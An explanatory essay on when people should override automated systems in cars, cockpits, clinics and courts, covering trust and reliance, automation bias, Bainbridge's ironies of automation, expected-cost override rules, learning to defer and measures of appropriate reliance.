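# When people should override automated decisions: driverless cars, cockpits, clinics and courts

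## What overriding an automated system means

A person overrides an automated system when they replace its action or recommendation with their own. For example, a driver brakes while cruise control is holding the car's speed, a doctor reads a scan as healthy although the software marked a tumour, or a judge releases a defendant whom a statistical tool rated as high risk. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. People who work with any such technology must choose whether to leave it alone or step in, and what that choice demands of them depends on how the system works.

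### Systems that act and systems that advise

Some automated systems act unless a person stops them, such as an autopilot that holds altitude or a car that keeps its lane. Others only advise. A diagnostic program may suggest a disease, or a risk tool may produce a score, but nothing happens to the patient or defendant until someone decides.

Suppose a car on a motorway begins to drift towards a barrier. To override it, the driver has to be watching already, notice the drift, realise that the car will not correct itself and get her hands to the wheel. If she does nothing, the car's action stands. At 108 kilometres an hour the car travels 30 metres every second, so it covers 60 metres if she hesitates for two seconds. This kind of override rarely requires difficult judgement, since anyone who sees the barrier coming knows what to do, but it does require attention beforehand and enough time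 to act.

A radiologist who disagrees with her software has time to look at the scan again. The difficulty is that she has to form her own view and then judge whether it is better than the program's, when the program may have been right about the last fifty scans and may be responding to something she cannot see.

The line between the two kinds can blur. A collision warning in a cockpit is only advice, but the pilot has seconds to decide whether to follow it. A caseworker with eighty files and a recommendation already on the form may accept it by default, and the advisory system then works much like one that acts.

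### Four possible outcomes

Cases differ by whether the system was right and whether the person followed or overrode it. The table shows the four combinations for a driver using a navigation app.

| | The person follows the system | The person overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Correct reliance: the app sends the driver round a traffic jam, and she takes the detour. | Harmful override: she ignores the detour, keeps to her usual road and sits in the jam. |
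| The system is wrong | Missed override: the app sends her over a bridge that closed last week, and she drives past the warning sign. | Useful override: she sees the sign and takes another road. |

The right-hand column needs some care, because an override is useful only if the system was wrong and the person was right. An override is harmful if the outcome is worse than it would have been had the person left the system alone. If a driver avoids the closed bridge by turning into a flooded lane and ends up worse off than she would have been at the bridge, her override was harmful even though the app was wrong. Overriding a correct system sometimes does no damage, as when a driver brakes a moment before the car would have braked anyway.

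"Right" and "wrong" are also simplifications, because a steering movement or a course of treatment can be better or worse by degrees. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead classes the system's advice as better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. "Right" and "wrong" are easier to work with, though, and they fit a common definition of "appropriate reliance" reported in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which is that people agree with the system when it is correct and disagree when it is incorrect.

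People often fail to override a system when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected the system's advice in only about 40% of the trials in which it was wrong. That rate comes from one set of tasks, so it can't be assumed to apply to cockpits or clinics.

The table records what happened but not why. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when a person's first answer already matches the system's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. For example, a doctor who agrees with a system's correct diagnosis may have reached the same diagnosis without it.

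### Who must watch the road?

SAE International, an engineers' association that sets standards for vehicles, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 according to how person and machine divide the work. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for overrides, and they can largely be told apart by who must watch the road.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch throughout and step in without waiting for a signal. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary table of the levels, puts Level 2 in the same group as a car with no automation because in both the human driver monitors the surroundings. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. Ford's BlueCruise, which was engaged in two fatal crashes in 2024, allows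 hands-free driving on certain highways, but it is still a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car monitors the road, but only under set conditions, such as on freeways, the example given in Machine Design's *SAE's 6 Levels of Self-Driving Cars*. The driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car signals. SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene", though it is better known as a takeover request. A Level 3 driver relies on it to know when to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver has to notice the need herself.

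At Level 4 the car still monitors the road, and no one on board has to take over within its set areas and conditions, so it can drive there without a human driver.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count systems that only alert the driver to hazards towards any level of driving automation, because they neither automate the driving task nor change the driver's role in it. For this purpose, a person is still driving a car that only beeps when it crosses a lane marking.

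### Trust and reliance

The levels specify what a driver must do, but what she actually does depends partly on how much she trusts the car. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the system to act or following its advice.

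Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, perhaps because the employer has removed the manual procedure.

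Definitions of trust differ. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See knew of such definitions and had good reason to avoid them, because treating trust as an intention or as behaviour confuses it with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own ability. A purely behavioural definition would count an exhausted nurse as trusting the software even if she accepted every suggestion only because she had no time to check.

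People's stated trust in an automated system only partly predicts whether they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in an AI system and then made decisions with its help. Their answers correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, which means the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Asking staff how they feel about a system therefore gives an organisation limited information about how they use it.

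Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in a given situation. Lee and See call the two mismatches overtrust, where trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, where it falls short of them. A driver with calibrated trust might expect the car to steer well on a clear motorway and badly in roadworks where old and new lane markings cross.

### Following too much and following too little

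Overreliance means depending on a system more than its performance warrants. A single missed override does not establish overreliance, because someone who reasonably follows a navigation app that is right 99 times in 100 will still occasionally arrive at a closed bridge. Good results do not rule it out either. Raees and Papangelis note that users of a highly accurate system can do well by accepting whatever it recommends, without ever showing that they could tell good advice from bad.

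Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to miss what the system does not flag, despite contrary evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, traces the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. People make a commission error when they act on incorrect advice and an omission error when they overlook a problem the system failed to flag; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both. A writer using a spell-checker can make both, by accepting a "correction" that mangles a surname and by leaving "form" in place of "from" because no red line appeared under it. Omission errors are harder to catch because the screen shows no recommendation to disagree with.

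Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice where one would accept the same advice from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015. A doctor who ignores a program's correct advice is not showing algorithm aversion if she would have ignored the same advice from a colleague.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places automation bias and algorithm aversion at opposite ends of a spectrum and describes the first as often the more dangerous. That ranking is hard to accept as a general rule, because which error does more harm depends on the case. A doctor who dismisses a correct cancer warning can do as much harm as one who accepts a false all-clear. Organisations also cannot assume that they have only one of the two problems. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports earlier findings that operators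 often underused automated aids and often relied on them too much.

Older work on automation has other names for these failures. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse." As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

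Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms. When the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate detector's alarms are mostly false. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test flags 8 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 7% of the alarms are real. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is responding sensibly most of the time, but will also ignore it when the danger is real.

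The same paper uses a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Fourteen years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had worked out what such a role does to the person in it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants with some examples from cockpits, begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These include monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

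Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading means that the plant is faulty or that he has misjudged his own adjustment. When he takes over, something is probably wrong, so he needs more skill than usual even though his own has faded.

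Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because people remember best what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators in active control have a mental picture of it, made up of their predictions and past decisions, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene quickly in an automated plant doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

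Bainbridge thought operators could not keep an up-to-date picture of the system by watching carefully. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

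Even an attentive monitor cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the owners chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no sound basis for judging that either, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

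Later researchers called the combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have stopped controlling a process lose both the skill and the awareness they need to resume control. The argument fits best where the system acts by itself and failures come quickly, but it also applies in part to systems that advise. A doctor or a judge usually has time to work out what is happening. However, Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in thinking the problem through, and having more time to decide doesn't change that.

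Her paper also contains evidence that automation can help people cope. In one study she cites, pilots using autopilot reported planning less in abnormal environmental conditions but more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. In another, overall control was better by hand when there was only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The effect of automation on a later override therefore depends on how the person uses the attention it frees.

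Bainbridge's advice to designers depends on how much time there is to respond to a failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. Where it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process. Where people still have to step in, she recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. By this reasoning, the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than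 specific responses.

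## Working out when an override is worth making

Whether to override a system depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose a program that reads chest scans recommends sending a patient home, but the doctor suspects a tumour and could order another scan. If she follows the program and it is wrong, the tumour goes untreated. If she overrides it and it is right, the patient gets a scan he does not need.

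Let *p* be the probability that the program is wrong, *F* the cost of wrongly following it and *O* the cost of wrongly overriding it. Following the program then has an expected cost of *p* × *F*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *O*. The doctor should override when following has the higher expected cost:

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*

If a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the program is wrong to report no tumour, she should override it when a missed tumour is more than nine times as bad as a needless scan. An override can therefore be worth making even when the system is probably right.

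If the program recommends another scan and the doctor would send the patient home, wrongly overriding it is the more serious mistake, because it could leave a tumour untreated, while wrongly following it leads only to an unnecessary scan. With the same 10% chance of error, she should follow the recommendation. A hospital would ignore this difference if it told its doctors to override whenever they felt 60% sure, whatever the program had recommended.

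When there are more than two options, the system and the person may both be wrong. A birdwatcher who rejects an app's "sparrow" in favour of "finch" gains nothing if the bird is a bunting. The *p* on the left of the rule must then be the probability that the system is wrong and the person is right.

### When the person and the system disagree

A system that is right 95% of the time is right less often when a competent person disagrees with it. Suppose there are two options, the person is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning the person is no more likely to be wrong when the system is. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases, first with independent errors and then with both wrong in 3% of cases.

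| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,075 | 8,300 |
| System right, person wrong | 1,425 | 1,200 |
| System wrong, person right | 425 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 300 |

If their errors are independent, the person and the system disagree in 1,850 cases, and the system is right in 1,425 of them, or 77%. Someone who overrode the system at every disagreement would make 1,425 harmful overrides and 425 useful ones. That is worthwhile only if wrongly following the system does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

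Assuming that the person and the system make errors independently probably overstates the case for overriding. A blurred scan is hard for both the doctor and the program, and a program that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. If both are wrong in 3% of cases, the system is right in 86% of disagreements, and routine overriding is worthwhile only if wrongly following the system does more than six times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. A person who could always tell which of them was right would then raise accuracy from 95% to only 97%, compared with 99.25% if errors were independent. In the 300 cases where both are wrong, they also agree, so no disagreement prompts a second look.

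These figures are averages, and a person may know that she is unusually good at a particular kind of case. If she is right on 99% of wrist fractures and the program is right on 95%, then the program is wrong in about 84% of their disagreements. If their errors are independent and equally harmful, she should override the program whenever she is more accurate than it is on that kind of case. To use this rule, she needs a record of how often she has been right, because her confidence may be misplaced.

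### Alarms for rare hazards

An average can also hide a large difference in reliability between a system's two answers. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds in 1% of safe situations, and 1 situation in 1,000 is hazardous. Among 100,000 situations, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 hazards and in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. As with the breast-cancer test, most alarms are false because the hazard is rare. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. But when the alarm stays silent, it is wrong only once in nearly 99,000 times.

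*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that collision warnings in cars have the same problem. Better sensors help, but only so much, because collisions are rare.

Even though most of these alarms are false, a driver should not necessarily ignore them. Ignoring all 1,098 would save 999 needless responses but let 99 hazards through, so it makes sense only if a missed hazard does less than about ten times the harm of a needless response. A glance at the road does far less than a tenth of the harm of a collision. Braking hard in heavy traffic can do much more harm than a glance, because the car behind may not stop in time. When there is time to check, a quick look may show whether the hazard is real, so the driver can often avoid having to choose between ignoring the alarm and fully acting on it.

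Some unneeded alarms are still informative. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones. A false alarm sounds at random, with no threat present, and the driver cannot make sense of it. An unnecessary alarm sounds in a situation that meets the algorithm's criteria for a hazard but doesn't seem dangerous to the driver. If a warning sounds as the car ahead slows to turn, the driver can see what triggered it and dismiss it without concluding that the next one will be wrong too.

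Designers can adjust how often an alarm is false by changing how much evidence it needs before it sounds. They usually choose the setting at which the alarm alone best balances detections against false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and its operator as two monitors whose errors partly coincide, and found that this setting is not the best one for the two together. An operator who hears many false alarms may check each alarm less carefully, so an alarm that catches slightly more hazards on its own could lead the pair to miss more.

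### Whether there is time

An override does no good if the person cannot complete it before the harm occurs. If a driver needs two seconds to brake and the car will hit the barrier in one, her certainty that the car is wrong makes no difference. When the timing is uncertain, as it often is, the benefit of overriding has to be multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being wrong, and wrongly following it does ten times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. If the override will take effect, it is clearly worthwhile, since 0.3 × 10 is more than 0.7 × 1. But if the person has only a 20% chance of finishing in time, and a late attempt prevents none of the harm, the expected benefit falls from 3 to 0.6. That is less than 0.7, so she should leave the system alone.

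A late override can also make things worse. When an engine fails during take-off, pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it has reached V1, because an aircraft that tries to stop after that point may run off the end of the runway. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that the crew has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and start to stop the aircraft. He calculated the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot or to a computer, allowing for false alerts and hesitant pilots, and found that the pilot should decide when the speed is well below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

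On this analysis, a pilot should have authority at one moment and lose it a few seconds later, even with the same information. Inagaki also considered a simpler remedy, a display that shows "abort" or "go". Pilots have to interpret an "engine failure" message, because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. In experiments, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between the pilot and the computer.

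Giving people more time involves a trade-off, which Jones describes for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the danger may pass by itself. A warning late enough to be nearly always right may leave no time to act.

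### Broken legs

The strongest reason to override an automated decision is that the person knows a decisive fact the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. A formula puts the probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so its success on other evenings no longer shows how reliable it is tonight, and the probability that it is wrong rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

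The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, almost settles the outcome, and is plainly missing from the formula. A driver has the same kind of fact when her navigation app directs her down a street that firefighters have just closed. Few facts are as clear-cut. For example, a doctor who feels that a patient "looks unwell" may have noticed something important, but she cannot be sure what it is or how much it should change the estimate.

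Meehl nevertheless criticised reliance on clinical judgement. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, found that his conclusion in favour of statistical prediction had "stood up extremely well". He had to answer the objection that statistics about groups cannot apply to individuals. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quoted, argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport was right that further facts could change the estimate, but the uniqueness of every person is no reason to raise or lower it. To improve on the group figure, someone has to know a further fact about the person and whether it makes reoffending more or less likely.

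People tend to see broken legs too often, partly because almost every case has something unusual about it. Suppose 10 of a caseworker's 1,000 cases contain a decisive fact that makes the system wrong. She spots all 10, but also thinks she sees such a fact in 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50. If she overrides the system every time, and it was right in 95% of those 50 cases, she will make about 47 harmful overrides and only 12 or 13 useful ones. If she thought she saw such a fact in only 0.5% of the other cases, she would make about 10 useful overrides and 5 harmful ones.

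A loan officer may count the same fact twice. She might mark an applicant down for having just changed jobs, although the credit score already reflects that. Mistaken overrides also often go unnoticed. If she refuses someone whose score qualified him for the loan, the bank never finds out whether he would have repaid. When she approves someone against the score and he repays, she sees the result and remembers it. Her experience can therefore make her more confident in her overrides without showing whether they were justified.

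### Deciding in advance who should decide

Designers can also decide beforehand whether a person or a machine should do a task, rather than leaving the person to judge each case as it arises. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a way to do this for detecting failures, based on expected value. The designer needs to know how likely the person and the machine each are to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones.

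The alarm described earlier misses 1 of 100 hazards and gives 999 false alarms in 100,000 situations. If a person watching the same situations would miss 10 of the hazards but raise only 100 false alarms, choosing the machine would avoid 9 misses but add 899 false alarms. The machine is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm; otherwise the person is. If the hazard became more common, the comparison would shift towards the machine, because it would prevent more misses for each extra false alarm.

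The method's results depend on how accurate the designer's numbers are. Inagaki cites Sheridan's earlier complaint that comparing people with machines requires data for the particular context, which are mostly unavailable. Inagaki adds that a person who is better than the machine at a task may not be better all day, since people tire and work less well under time pressure. A single miss rate for a whole shift could hide the hours when the machine would do better.

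A computer can also make the choice case by case. In "learning to defer", an algorithm learns both to answer and to identify which cases to pass to a person. An older approach, rejection learning, passes on the cases where the algorithm's confidence is lowest, which can be wasteful because the person may be no better at them. If an algorithm has a 30% chance of being wrong about a faint image and the radiologist has a 40% chance, the algorithm should keep the case. If it has a 5% chance of being wrong about another image and she has a 1% chance, there is a reason to pass that one on, even though the algorithm's confidence is fairly high.

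Consulting a person also takes up her time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out a version in which the penalty for deferring is the penalty for the expert's errors plus a fixed penalty for consulting her. Suppose the algorithm has a 20% chance of error, the expert has a 10% chance, and an error carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for consulting her is 0.05, the algorithm should defer, since 0.10 + 0.05 is less than 0.20. If it is 0.15, the total rises to 0.25, and the algorithm should answer by itself even though the expert is half as likely to err.

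*Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) compared learning to defer with rejection learning. When both passed on the same share of cases, the model that had learned to defer was more accurate, because it could adapt to the strengths and weaknesses of the person receiving them. The best of these models also outperformed both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. The number of errors the model and expert make together is hard to minimise directly, so the paper used a smoother measure instead. This measure is "consistent", which means that minimising it with enough data leads to the best division of cases.

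A radiologist who receives only the hardest scans may slow down, tire or lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. The 2024 paper does not account for this, because it explicitly treats the expert as fixed. More recent work relaxes some of the usual assumptions. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) handles missing expert answers and controls how the workload is distributed, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts to vary.

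Deferral cannot replace overrides altogether. It relieves people of having to notice errors, but only those the algorithm can predict. If a formula has no information about the professor's broken leg, nothing in its data would mark tonight as a difficult case, so the decision will not be passed to a person. Someone still has to be able to step in with the missing fact.

### Do people and AI do better together?

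If people overrode AI systems only when they should, a person and a system together would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this against 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small gap by the usual convention. It beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Assistance can therefore look successful in a study that compares only assisted and unassisted people, even when the software would have done better alone.

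The average combines opposite results. When the person alone was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

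They describe two tasks from one earlier experiment that fit this explanation. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. Since each review was either fake or genuine, participants' harmful overrides must have outnumbered their useful ones by about 4 per 100 reviews. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people using the AI 90%. If errors were independent, people who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would have reached about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so participants came much closer to the best possible result on the birds.

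The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of a person and an AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts it does clearly better, but just three of the experiments used a division set in advance, too few to show whether this works.

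The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and most were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Results were better in experiments that divided the work between person and AI, but this finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

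The second result is less certain than the larger number of papers makes it look. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, and the experiments behind them may not be typical. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments on different kinds of AI produced results in the same direction.

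Neither analysis shows that organisations should remove people whenever the AI scores higher. Many of the experiments measured accuracy, which counts every error equally, whereas the override rule depends on how much harm each error does. If a doctor working with a program orders ten needless scans but catches one tumour that the program alone would have missed, the pair is less accurate than the program, but a hospital may still have good reason to prefer the pair.

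## Measuring whether trust matches the system's performance

To apply the override rule, people need an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. They rarely calculate that probability and mostly go by how much they trust the system. An organisation that wants its staff to override well therefore has to find out whether their trust matches what the system can do, and whether they act on that trust in the right cases.

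### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide whether to trust automation. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A driver might trust a lane-keeping system because it has kept her car in its lane for a year, because she knows that it follows the painted lines, or because she read in the manual that its makers designed it for motorways.

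If a driver knows only the car's record, one bad failure takes away her only reason to trust it. Lee and See argue, largely from research on trust between people, that trust with a single basis is more volatile than trust with several. Knowing how the car works also helps her predict failures she has never seen, such as what it might do where the lane markings have worn away.

Lee and See credit the idea of calibrated trust to Muir's 1987 work on people and decision aids, and to later work by Lee and Moray. They add two other tests of whether trust is appropriate. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

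Suppose a lane-keeping system copes with 99% of clear motorway stretches, 90% of stretches in heavy rain and 60% of stretches with roadworks. A driver who expects 85%, 83% and 81% is right on average, but her trust has poor resolution because it falls by only 4 percentage points while the system's capability falls by 39. She trusts the system too little on the clear motorway and far too much in the roadworks. If she rightly trusts the car's speed control more than its steering, her trust has functional specificity. If her trust drops as soon as snow begins to cover the lines, it has temporal specificity.

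The driver's expectations are easy to compare with the car's record because both are percentages. Most studies measure trust on scales that don't allow this comparison, because nobody can say what reliability a trust score of 5 out of 7 corresponds to. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) observes that driving researchers more often judge whether trust matches performance than measure it. Asking people how often they expect the system to succeed under stated conditions would at least give a figure to compare with its actual success rate.

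### Questionnaires, gaze and interventions

A widely used questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) asks people to rate statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) recounts that Wojton and colleagues objected that such statements treat machines as having intentions, so the answers may partly reflect how human the system seems. Their own questionnaire has nine statements about how well people understand the system and how well it performs. Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is separate from trust or only the low end of it. Answers to the negative statements often form a separate group in statistical analyses, but *Trust in automated vehicles* suggests that the negative wording may cause this.

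A person's general attitude to automation poorly predicts whether they will notice its failures. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of "complacency" towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. One explanation they offer is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, though they say this needs more research.

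Researchers can also watch what people do. Drivers who report more trust tend to look at the road less often, and a camera can record where they look throughout a drive without interrupting them. But a driver may also look away because she is tired or absorbed in a message, and she may look at the road without noticing what is on it. Skin sensors detect changes in sweating, which accompany fear but also effort, excitement and heat.

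Intervention counts are also hard to interpret. An operator who never steps in may trust the system, be too busy, or have had nothing to correct. The time drivers take to resume control is also ambiguous. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites one study in which drivers who could see the system's uncertainty trusted it less and took over faster, and another in which initial trust had no reliable effect on takeover time.

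### Why agreement alone proves nothing

Many studies of advisory systems report how often people's final answers match the system's, or how often people switch to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the system was right. Suppose two nurses each use a program that answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and each overrides it 10 times, so both agree with it 90% of the time. The first nurse overrides it on the 10 questions it gets wrong, so all her answers are correct. The second overrides it on 10 questions it gets right, so she gets only 80 correct.

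Adding accuracy separates these two nurses but doesn't show which answers they would have got right without the program. To find out, researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues used this procedure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) to score two abilities separately. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the system's answer when it is correct. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the system is wrong.

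Suppose a dermatologist sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, once before seeing a program's answers and once after. The dermatologist's first answer differs from the program's in 60 cases.

| First answers | Cases | Final answer right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, program right | 40 | 28 | Relative AI reliance: 70% |
| Dermatologist right, program wrong | 20 | 9 | Relative self-reliance: 45% |

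In the first row, she corrects 28 mistakes and makes 12 harmful overrides. In the second, she makes 9 useful overrides and misses 11. The advice raises her number of right answers from 20 to 37, but she would have had 40 by always following the program.

An organisation needs both scores, because someone who always follows the program gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes her mind gets the reverse. The dermatologist switched in 39 of the 60 cases, or 65%. Someone who switched at random at that rate would score about 65% and 35%, which add up to 100%, and would get about 33 cases right. The dermatologist's scores add up to 115% and she got 37 cases right, so she can tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

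These scores need a lot of data. A score of 45% from only 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Cases in which the system is wrong and the person is right are also rare when both are accurate. In the earlier example with independent errors, they occur 425 times in 10,000, so it takes about 470 cases to collect 20 of them.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also change how they think, by making them look harder or by making them reluctant to back down. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it straight away, which is somewhat reassuring. The participants in such studies are a bigger concern. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them the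 participants were novices, often crowd workers. We can learn little from their scores about how a dermatologist would do. An employer also can't calculate these scores for its own staff if its software shows the advice at once, because there is no first answer to compare.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

The dermatologist did worse than the program alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But she also gave up 11 of her 20 correct answers, which suggests that she should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to this contradiction because it doesn't separate how often people follow the system from how well they choose when to follow it.

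They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the system's answer when it differs from their own. The dermatologist's reliance is 65%. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell which answer was right would follow the program in 40 of the 60 disagreements, or 67%. The dermatologist followed it about as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases.

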